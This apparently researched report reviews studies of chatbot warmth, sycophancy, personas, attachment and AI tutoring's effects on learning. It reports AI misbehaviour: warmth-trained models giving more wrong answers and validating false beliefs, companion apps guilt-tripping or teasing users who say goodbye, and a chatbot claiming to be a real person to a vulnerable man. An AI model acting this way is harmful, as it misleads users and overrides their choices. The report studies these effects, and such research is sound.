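| Subject of the questions | Average increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
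| Trivia | 4.9 points |

Warmth training raised the error rate on plainly worded questions by an average of 7.4 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The paper's abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points.

The gap grew when the user added something personal, reaching 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. But it shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. The coffee seller who writes "I'm so low about all this, but I think customers will stay a year" is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer than one who just asks how long customers stay.

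A warm model can mislead without stating a clear falsehood. The Oxford Internet Institute's public summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

The researchers checked four other explanations for the errors:

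- Training might have damaged the models in general. But the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average instead of 877. Adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only slightly, to 7.0 points.
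- Any retraining might cause errors. To check this, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The change in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.
- The effect might be peculiar to fine-tuning. Asking for warmth in the system prompt also reduced accuracy, though less and not as consistently.

These checks make warmth training the most likely cause, but "warmth" here included validating the user's feelings. The models may have learned to validate beliefs as well, in which case a kind style without validation might do less damage. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Nobody has shown that either would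 work, and companies may already do something similar.

A friendly style can also improve performance. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked people to find an embassy on the map of an unfamiliar city. They randomly assigned chatbot users to a friendly version or a direct, task-focused one, both of which gave the same route step by step. People were more satisfied with the friendly version. It also significantly raised the share who completed the task, but only among women. In a control group that followed written directions, women and men did equally well.

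The friendly version also repeated directions when people seemed confused and sometimes added tips about landmarks, so some of its advantage may have come from this extra help. The experiment measured performance with the chatbot present and did not test whether people could then find a second embassy alone.

The map task used a route fixed in advance, so a friendly tone could not change it. Warmth training let the content change along with the tone. A company could try to get the benefit without the errors by producing the answer in one step, rewording it kindly in another, and then checking that both versions contain the same facts. For the coffee seller, the reworded answer would still have to include the $20 loss per customer.

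### Claimed feelings and personas

The longest controlled test of a friend-like manner in chatbots lasted four weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot built on an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. They varied the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its answers towards a trait. Adding more of the vector made the chatbot friendlier, and subtracting it made the chatbot colder and more formal.

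The friendly versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences they had never had, talked about themselves and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of friendliness, to personal or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats.

The table compares people who had friend-like versions with people who had distant ones.

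| Outcome | Difference on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no significant difference) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.9 |

The friend-like chatbots became less appealing with time. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that tested both for a day would greatly overestimate how much users would like the friend-like one a month later. But users' sadness at parting with the chatbots grew over the weeks, and it grew faster with the friend-like versions. Much of that rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

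Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing early signs of dependency because their sadness at parting was rising while their liking for the chatbot was falling. They estimate that a friend-like manner increased this share by about 4 percentage points, or one extra case for every 23 people. The estimate rises to one for every 11 when a friend-like chatbot that discussed personal topics is compared with a distant one that discussed politics. The classifications depend on whether people's ratings rose or fell, so even a mild change could count, and they are not clinical diagnoses.

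The chatbot's friend-like manner did not measurably improve wellbeing over the month of conversations. Its estimated effect on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so the average person is unlikely to benefit by any practical amount, though a small group still could.

Moderately friendly versions produced the most liking and attachment, while the friendliest version put some people off. A designer who chooses a setting halfway up the scale as a safe compromise may therefore be choosing the one that produces the most attachment. The typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat friend-like, at 0.28 on a scale where attachment peaked at 0.5.

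People who talked for a month to friend-like versions of the chatbot, which claimed to have feelings and experiences, also became more inclined to think that AI systems in general are conscious, although most still thought they are not. A single conversation had no such effect. Nobody can say with confidence whether this belief is right, but users formed it partly from the chatbot's claims about made-up experiences.

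The trial cannot show which of these features caused the attachment, because the steering vector changed them together. Participants also attended scheduled sessions, so the trial does not show how often they would have come back on their own.

A persona can mislead users more directly when it claims to be a real person. In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci cite a Reuters report about a 76-year-old man with cognitive decline who died after exchanges with a flirtatious chatbot. The chatbot had repeatedly told him it was real and invited him to meet. One case cannot show how common such confusion is. But a false claim to be human misleads users about whom to trust, and the users least able to spot it may be most at risk.

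### Memory and voice

Memory seems to matter less than a friendly manner. In the four-week trial, people noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier chats, but memory did not make it more engaging, likeable or helpful. Memory did move people's view of the chatbot 3 points towards "friend". Friend-like versions without memory also seemed 13 points more personalised to people than distant ones.

Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found in their three-week study of advice that people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it had no record of their earlier conversations.

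Memory could still affect judgement if it helps a chatbot fit its answers to what the user already thinks. *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, describes psychiatric researchers' proposal that sycophancy, mirroring of the user's language and heavy personalisation reinforce each other. The psychiatrist Marc Augustin says mirroring and personalisation make people feel they are talking to someone rather than to a system. This explanation comes from a review of cases, and the four-week trial measured too few beliefs to test it. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic, so companies have a reason to test for sycophancy with memory switched on.

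Voice has a clearer effect on use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

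People used text for an average of 4.4 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6 minutes and the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes. The expressive voice increased use by about 40% over text. Among people who spent similar amounts of time, users of either voice were slightly less lonely than text users and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These advantages faded among heavier users. Heavy users of the neutral voice also socialised less with other people than heavy users of text.

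The result contradicts a simple rule that more human-like design causes more attachment, but it is hard to interpret. The comparison adjusts for time spent, which the voices increased, so it leaves out any effect that works through longer use. The text and voice versions also differed in content. Text users got ChatGPT's default behaviour, which showed empathy in 47% of messages, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral one. In 14% of its messages, the expressive voice ignored signs that the user was uncomfortable or needed space, compared with 3% for text.

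Across all versions, people who used the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The trial did not assign people to long or short use, so this is a correlation, and lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer.

The same limit applies to the project's observational data, which come from records of ordinary ChatGPT use. Fang and colleagues describe their trial as part of this broader project, which Phang and colleagues present in a separate paper. The observational data involve no random assignment, so combining them with the trial's results into one finding about ChatGPT and loneliness would be a mistake.

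The MIT and OpenAI trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a Fortune article by Osmonbekov (2026), describes a larger French trial that did have one. Half of its 12,365 adults had personal conversations with chatbots over 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but their loneliness rose relative to the control group and their life satisfaction fell. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

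The article gives the direction of these changes but not their size. The French trial also tested the effect of having personal conversations with a chatbot, so a less human-like one might have had the same results. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but the article mentions no comparison group.

### Goodbyes and unprompted messages

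When a user says goodbye, the company learns that they have decided to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion chatbots respond. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two people judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss or ignoring the goodbye.

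| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% across the first five apps, or about 31% with Flourish included. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose), shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave. The replies came after four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship. The audit cannot show whether the companies designed the replies or whether they resulted from the models' training.

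The researchers then tested the effect on 1,161 US adults. Each person chatted with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
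| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaining that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one. The paper's summary reports an increase of up to 14 times, a ratio that is large because so few people continued after a polite goodbye. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

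People stayed out of curiosity after the hint and wrote back out of anger after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% were just being polite. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this is close to a pure case of moreishness, because the users had just made a reflective decision to stop.

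The extra minute may also hurt the company later. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these tactics made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to quit the app and more likely to criticise it to others. Needy and coercive replies produced the worst reactions. These are stated intentions, so they do not show how many customers would leave, but they suggest that a message that lengthens a session could also lower retention.

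The harm the experiment shows is that a reply can briefly override a user's decision to end the conversation. It did not measure what people believed or how well they reasoned. A company can detect this harm in its own logs by counting the messages sent after a goodbye, and can leave those messages out of its measures of success.

Unprompted messages raise a similar question, but the trials by Kirk and colleagues and Fang and colleagues used planned sessions, so neither tested what happens when the chatbot writes first. Such messages would probably increase return visits just by reminding people that the app exists. They also make retention a weaker sign of usefulness, since the company prompted the visit. A company could measure the effect by sending the messages to a randomly chosen half of its users. If the coffee seller asked for a reminder to count cancellations on Friday, the message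 helps with a plan the seller made, while a message saying "I miss you" does not.

### Whether attachment harms reasoning

A user may feel attached to a chatbot and still check what it says, so whether attachment makes people reason worse is a separate question. Most of these experiments measured attachment or performance, but not both. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment and wellbeing, as did Fang and colleagues. The warmth experiment measured the accuracy of models without testing any users, and the map task measured performance but not attachment.

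The five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues on sycophancy and personal relationships come closest to covering both. In one of them, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. The differences were small, and the researchers did not observe any later conversations.

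The three-week study assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot. They did not spend less time with other people. Their lower satisfaction seems to have depended on how close the chatbot came to making them feel as understood as the people in their lives did.

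The measures of reasoning barely changed. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views, no less intellectually humble and no more inclined to rate themselves above the average person than users of the neutral one. A further study with 1,099 people found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not increase how much they blamed the other person in a conflict. Cheng and colleagues reported a stronger effect, perhaps because they used a chatbot that condemned the user as the comparison.

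The chatbot changed where people wanted to go for advice without measurably changing how they thought. This shift could still harm their judgement later, because friends can point out that someone is being unfair, and a person who no longer asks them loses that check. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. Three weeks may be too short to see the consequences, and the study did not test whether people could recognise bad advice.

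None of these studies directly tested whether attachment to a chatbot makes people worse at checking its work. A direct test would give some people a friend-like version of a chatbot and others a plain version for a month, then have both versions make the same harmless mistake in a budget. If users of the friend-like version caught the mistake less often, and the most attached among them caught it least often, that would be good evidence that attachment impairs checking.

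Clinicians report seeing both problems. Hindustan Times reports that the American Psychological Association surveyed more than 1,200 psychologists in April 2026. 36% said patients had become dependent on a chatbot, and 15% said patients had developed distorted thinking or delusions. These are shares of psychologists, not of patients. People in treatment also differ from other users, and the survey cannot show whether the chatbot caused a problem or attracted people who already had one. Many of the psychologists also said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy ways of coping.

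### The case for human-like chatbots

People may tell a friendly chatbot things that they would keep from a form or a search engine. In the four-week trial, a friend-like manner increased people's comfort with sharing personal information by 2.5 points, a small gain on an already high average of 68 out of 100. This greater openness also exposes more private information, but a chatbot can give better advice if the coffee seller admits to borrowing the advertising money.

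A warm tone may also stop people from giving up. Branch and Covaci compared warm and neutral replies to three invented users: someone in a crisis, someone who mistakes the chatbot for a daughter, and someone whose application to an institution has been rejected. They argue that warmth could help the person in crisis keep seeking help and the rejected applicant persist with the paperwork. But it could also imply promises that the chatbot cannot keep. "I can stay with you" suggests company beyond the session, and a person with dementia may be comforted but miss the statement that the chatbot is not a relative. In their view, the right amount of warmth depends on whether the chatbot can do what its tone implies. They did not test the replies on users.

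Other critics object to treating attachment as a problem at all. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue that companies and regulators presume that people who relate to a chatbot socially have misunderstood what it is. They write that many of these people know it is software and use long conversations to think, learn and express themselves. Limits on such conversations would most burden neurodivergent people and others whose ways of thinking or socialising already meet with suspicion. Without a chatbot, some of them may have nobody to talk to.

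OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. Bye and Kuhlmann say that commentators treated users' protests as proof of dependency and ignored what users said they had lost. This presumption of dependency is hard to challenge, because any complaint is taken as further evidence for it.

The trials support part of this objection. Of the people who talked to a chatbot every weekday for a month, 77% did not show the pattern that Kirk and colleagues associate with dependency. A few people may also have benefited even though the average effect on wellbeing was zero. But users' reports that a chatbot helps them think do not establish whether it does, just as the phishing students' sense of having learned did not establish whether they had. Researchers could recruit people who report this benefit and test their reasoning after a month with long conversations and after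 a month without them.

Bye and Kuhlmann accept that companies can exploit simulated affection, and that children and people in crisis face serious risks. Their objection therefore applies much more to a cap on conversation length or a ban on memory, which would remove something these users value, than to a rule against guilt-tripping people who say goodbye. That rule takes nothing from users, because it restricts the company's conduct and leaves them free to interpret the relationship as they wish.

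### Choices for an assistant, a tutor and a companion

The evidence does not support one level of human-likeness for every product. The table gives a reasonable starting point for three kinds.

| Choice | General assistant | Tutor | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Mild | Encourages effort, but does not soften corrections | High, if accuracy holds |
| Claimed feelings | None | None | Only within fiction the user has chosen |
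| Persona | A consistent style | A consistent style, or characters in exercises | The user's choice, but never a claim to be human |
| Memory | Facts the user can see and delete | Past mistakes and progress | Shared history the user can see and delete |
| Voice | Optional | Optional | Optional, with checks on heavy use |
| Unprompted messages | Only those the user requests | Agreed practice reminders | Only those the user requests |
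| Goodbye | Brief and polite | Brief, with the next practice date | Brief and polite |

The recommendation on goodbyes is the best supported, because an experiment isolated the effect and found that people stayed without enjoying it. The advice on personas and unprompted messages relies more on judgement.

Friend-like behaviour gives a general assistant few benefits to justify its risks. It made the chatbot more engaging but no more helpful, and much of that appeal faded within a month. The company should test the finished chatbot's accuracy on users who sound sad or state a mistaken belief, because tests with only ordinary questions would miss much of the damage warmth training can do.

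A tutoring chatbot has a better reason to be warm, because it needs to keep students from giving up. The map task suggests that a supportive style can help some people finish, at least when the correct content is fixed in advance, as it often is in tutoring exercises. The tutor should praise a student for checking a calculation but still mark an incorrect answer wrong.

A companion chatbot cannot avoid creating attachment, since a bond is much of what its users want. Its maker can still choose not to take advantage of users when they try to leave, as Flourish's replies show. The maker should also ask users every few months how satisfied they are with their relationships with other people, because usage logs would not have revealed the small decline in satisfaction that the three-week study found. If the maker plans to retire a model or remove a persona, it should give notice and let users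 keep their conversations, since some will lose something they valued.

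## Testing whether users learn

A chatbot can be honest and free of false warmth and still leave its user unable to do the task alone. Suppose it finds the coffee seller's missing $20 and rebuilds the budget correctly, so the seller now has a sound plan. If the seller plans a tea subscription next spring without help and again forgets to compare the advertising cost with what a customer brings in, the conversation has taught the seller very little.

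### Scores with and without the chatbot

To test for this, a researcher randomly assigns people to practise a skill with or without a chatbot. Everyone then tries similar problems without one. The trial produces two results:

Effect on assisted work = practice score with the chatbot − practice score of the comparison group

Effect on learning = unaided score of the chatbot group − unaided score of the comparison group

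One can be positive while the other is negative. Both need a comparison group, because a drop in someone's score without the chatbot does not show that the chatbot did harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the paper does not attribute the gap to AI.

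### A trial in a Turkish high school

The best-known trial of this kind took place in autumn 2023, in about fifty mathematics classes in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which *PNAS* published in 2025. Their 2024 preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

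Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students practised on problems their teachers had written, then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. The practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades, and independent graders marked the papers.

The classes differed only in the practice period. One group had their textbook and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and was instructed to help with the problem and do as the student asked. A third had GPT Tutor, a version instructed to give hints but never the full solution. GPT Tutor also had the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both from teachers.

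The main analysis covers 839 students. Scores in the table are out of 100. Each chatbot group's score is the comparison group's average plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

| Group | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| Guarded chatbot | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no significant difference) |

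The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 13.7 points but lowered exam scores by 5.4 points, so a school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that the chatbot was helping.

The guarded chatbot prevented most of this loss but did not improve learning. Its users scored more than twice as high as the comparison group in practice but no better in the exam, so a high practice score was a poor indication of what a student had learned. Their scores fell by about 33 points when they lost access to the chatbot, compared with about 15 points for users of the plain one. Judging the chatbots by this drop would therefore wrongly identify the guarded one as more harmful.

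Both chatbots narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice. In the exam the gap was back to its usual size.

The size of the harm is uncertain. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Donohue and Christensen, 2024), a student project later updated with the original data, reproduced the main result. Its 95% confidence interval for the plain chatbot's effect on the exam is a loss of 1.0 to 9.8 points, or 3% to 31%. Donohue and Christensen caution that a trial with about fifty classes can barely detect an effect of this size. For the guarded chatbot, the interval runs from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 2.2, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

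Students misjudged how the chatbots had affected them. Users of the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam than the comparison group. Users of the guarded one wrongly thought they had done significantly better. A company that asked students how much they had learned would therefore have missed the plain chatbot's harm and reported a benefit that the guarded one did not have.

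### Why the plain chatbot did harm

When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain GPT-4 chatbot to solve each of these problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. So one possible explanation is that it taught students wrong methods.

The results better fit another explanation, that students copied answers without working through them. If the chatbot's faulty methods had misled them, they should have done worst on exam problems that matched practice problems where the chatbot tended to make logical errors. Bastani and colleagues found no evidence of that. The chatbot's arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its logical errors did, although students who were reading the solutions should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. Students' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?"

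This matters for judging newer models, which make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. If students lost marks because they skipped the work, a more accurate chatbot would raise their practice scores without helping them learn. It might even lead more of them to copy its answers.

The trial can't show how much of the guarded chatbot's advantage came from withholding answers, because that chatbot also had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes. A cleaner comparison would give both versions the same solutions and notes and let only one reveal the answer.

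Students sent more messages to the guarded chatbot, and the number rose as they got used to it. They also spent 13% more time with it, so a company choosing between the two chatbots by time spent would have picked the one that was better for learning. But a teacher and a member of staff were in the room to stop students from opening other websites. At home, a student who wants the answer can get it from another chatbot in seconds.

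*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, as saying that he had not expected AI to harm learning at all. Sungu also points out that they tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions. The exam came straight after practice, so the trial did not measure how much students remembered later.

### Programmers learning a new library

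In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well 52 professional programmers learned Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once, with or without AI help. None of them had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks as fast as they could, and everyone could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Then they all took a 27-point quiz without AI.

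The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to InfoQ (2026). This is a large effect, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks, a median of three versus one, and had to fix them themselves.

People who used the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, all of them completed both tasks, which four of the 26 people without it did not. Some users spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to the assistant.

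More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and sells a coding assistant, describes them as mostly junior. Even experienced programmers are beginners with an unfamiliar library, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

Unlike the Turkish students, these programmers had some idea of what they had missed. Those without the assistant reported learning more, and some of those with it wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

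Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
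| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked for explanations scored about as well as those who worked without AI, or better. The two highest scorers received complete code and then asked the assistant questions about it, so receiving complete code did not by itself prevent learning. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but scored no better.

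The groups are tiny, and people chose their own pattern of use. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers, so the table cannot prove that their questions caused the higher scores. To test that, a researcher would have to assign people to assistants that only explain, only write code, or do both.

### Where designed tutoring helped

Several trials have found that a chatbot can teach well when teachers design it for the purpose. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared a chatbot tutor with class sessions in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Each of the 194 students studied one topic at home with the tutor and another in class. With the tutor, students gained about twice as much on a test straight after the lesson. They also took less time and reported more engagement and motivation, according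 to the review of earlier work in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*.

The comparison was demanding because Kestin's classes were more interactive than ordinary lectures. According to The Hechinger Report, his students first work on problems together and get explanations after some struggle. Kestin gave the tutor the same activities and the feedback notes he planned to use in class. He instructed it to encourage students to try a problem first, though it eventually revealed the answer.

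Several differences likely help explain why this tutor improved learning while the guarded chatbot in Turkey only avoided harm. The Harvard students were meeting the material for the first time, whereas the Turkish students had just watched their teacher review it. The Harvard tutor also led students through a planned lesson instead of waiting for questions about a worksheet. And Harvard students may be unusually willing to work when nobody is watching. Kestin and Miller suggest using such a tutor to introduce hard material before class, which would free class time for advanced problems and group work, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024).

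Worked solutions can also teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with help from ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by 1.85% with no help. Scores also rose more with ChatGPT's help than with the tutors', but that difference could have been due to chance.

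*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on a trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools who used Eedi, an online mathematics platform. When pupils needed help, they chatted either with a human tutor or with LearnLM, whose messages a human tutor checked before they were sent. The tutors approved most of them unchanged. Pupils helped by LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils helped by tutors alone.

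This is good evidence that the model's messages were sound, but weaker evidence about an unsupervised chatbot, even if the tutors rarely had to step in. Tutors may also have picked up ideas from LearnLM and used them in their own sessions, which would make the measured difference too small. The paper cautions that the trial did not measure longer-term learning.

These results do not contradict the Turkish one. Each tutor had prepared material or a human checking its work, and each trial used a different comparison, either a class, no help, or a human tutor. None of the trials tested what happens when students use a general chatbot for homework on their own.

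### How learning modes work

The large chatbot companies now offer settings meant for students. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in April 2025, initially for universities. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT that July, and Google added Guided Learning, built on LearnLM, to Gemini in August. All three ask questions and break a problem into steps before giving an answer.

At its launch, study mode consisted mainly of a system prompt, so the underlying model was the same one that answers directly in an ordinary chat. The guarded chatbot in Turkey worked in the same way, and its published instructions show what such a prompt contains. It was to:

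- ask what the student had done so far and where they were stuck, and hold back help until they replied
- point out a mistake and explain why it was wrong
- start with as little information as possible, and give more if the student still struggled
- refuse to give the full solution, even if the student asked it to play a role or ignore its instructions
- confirm a correct answer, but ask for the reasoning if the student had produced it without help.

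A chatbot in such a mode might first ask the coffee seller how much money one customer brings in before leaving. If the seller doesn't know, it could hint that the plan already includes a monthly figure and a number of months. Once the seller works out the answer, $40, the chatbot would ask how much the business spent to win that customer. Later it might check understanding with a new case, such as a tea subscription that earns $7 a month from each customer for six months and spends $45 per customer on advertising. A seller who has understood will see that this business loses $3 per customer.

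Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has two settings of this kind. In its Explanatory style it writes all the code and comments on its choices, while in its Learning style it also leaves some pieces for the user to write. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked for explanations with their code scored well, which is some reason to think that even the less demanding Explanatory style could help. But those people wanted the explanations, and a user who gets them automatically can scroll past them.

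Hints can also fail. A tutor that answers every message with another question may exhaust a student who lacks a necessary fact, and one that gives the answer after two complaints teaches students that complaining works. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reviewed earlier work and found no study of whether a guarded tutor changes its help as a student stays stuck.

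The evidence for learning modes is mostly indirect. Shen and Tamkin mention the learning modes in ChatGPT and Claude Code as possible aids to learning but did not test them. The guarded chatbot in Turkey is the closest match to study mode in a large trial, but it had teachers' solutions and lists of mistakes for every problem. A general learning mode has to predict a student's likely mistakes without that material. A fair test would assign students to study mode or ordinary ChatGPT for a term and give them an exam some weeks later.

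### Whether people choose to be taught

A learning mode only helps people who turn it on and leave it on. Users can switch back to ordinary answers or open another chat, so a mode that teaches well may still have little effect.

When people can choose how to use AI, some use it to support their thinking and others use it to get answers. *Examining Variation* cites a survey of university students in science and engineering in which 54% said they used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% said they used it as a shortcut to answers, though some may have described their own use too favorably. Shen and Tamkin's recordings show a similar split, since 12 of the 24 people they classified used the assistant in one of the three ways associated with high scores. FutureEd's *From the Field* adds that Anthropic found many university students apparently using Claude to get answers.

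Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies show how tempting a quick answer can be. In the first, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did. These were paid workers with nothing to gain from knowing the library afterwards, so students might be less likely to use AI if they care about the subject and not just the deadline.

Students may adapt when they can't get a direct answer. In the Turkish trial, a substantial share of conversations with the guarded chatbot contained only attempts and requests for help, with no request for the answer, while very few conversations with the plain chatbot were like this. But the students could not leave, so a company can't learn from the trial how many would have stayed if given the choice.

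A hypothetical example shows why that number matters. Suppose students lose 5.4 points from unguarded use, as they did in Turkey, and none from guarded use. If a company offers an optional learning mode and 15% of students use it, the average loss falls from 5.4 points to about 4.6. If the company makes the mode compulsory and 40% of students leave for a plain chatbot elsewhere, the average loss across all the original students is about 2.2 points. The compulsory mode is better for learning, even though the company loses users.

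A school can avoid this problem more easily than a company because the school can limit its computers to one chatbot, though it cannot control what students use at home.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could settle much of this from their own logs. They could publish how many homework conversations begin in a learning mode, how many are still in it after ten messages and, most usefully, how often users leave it and ask the same question again in an ordinary chat. If users often do this, the mode is delaying answers without changing how people work.

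### Quick answers and long sessions

A chatbot can harm learning without keeping people talking. Ready answers let a student finish sooner, with fewer messages, but the student misses what they would have learned by spending more time on the work.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, found this pattern among 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12, whom they followed for 30 months. They compared how scores changed as students took up AI at different times. Homework scores rose by 18% and time spent on homework fell by 30%. Within six months, scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores on entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

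This was not a randomised trial. A student who is losing interest in school might both start using AI and do worse in exams, and comparing changes over time removes only part of that problem. The losses are also larger than the one in the Turkish experiment, which is another reason for some caution. If the delay is real, though, a trial that ends after one afternoon or even one term could miss most of the damage.

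Harm from prolonged use appears in a company's records as increased engagement. A chatbot that hints at "one more thing" after a user says goodbye, or agrees with a user's false belief for weeks, adds messages and hours of use.

| | Ready answers | Prolonged use |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The user skips the work that would have taught them | The user stays after the benefit has ended, or becomes surer of a mistake |
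| What usage logs show | Short sessions | Long sessions and many messages |
| Objectives that can encourage it | Fast task completion, immediate ratings | Time spent, messages sent |
| What might reduce it | Asking for an attempt first, then testing users without the chatbot | Letting people leave, and not rewarding added time |

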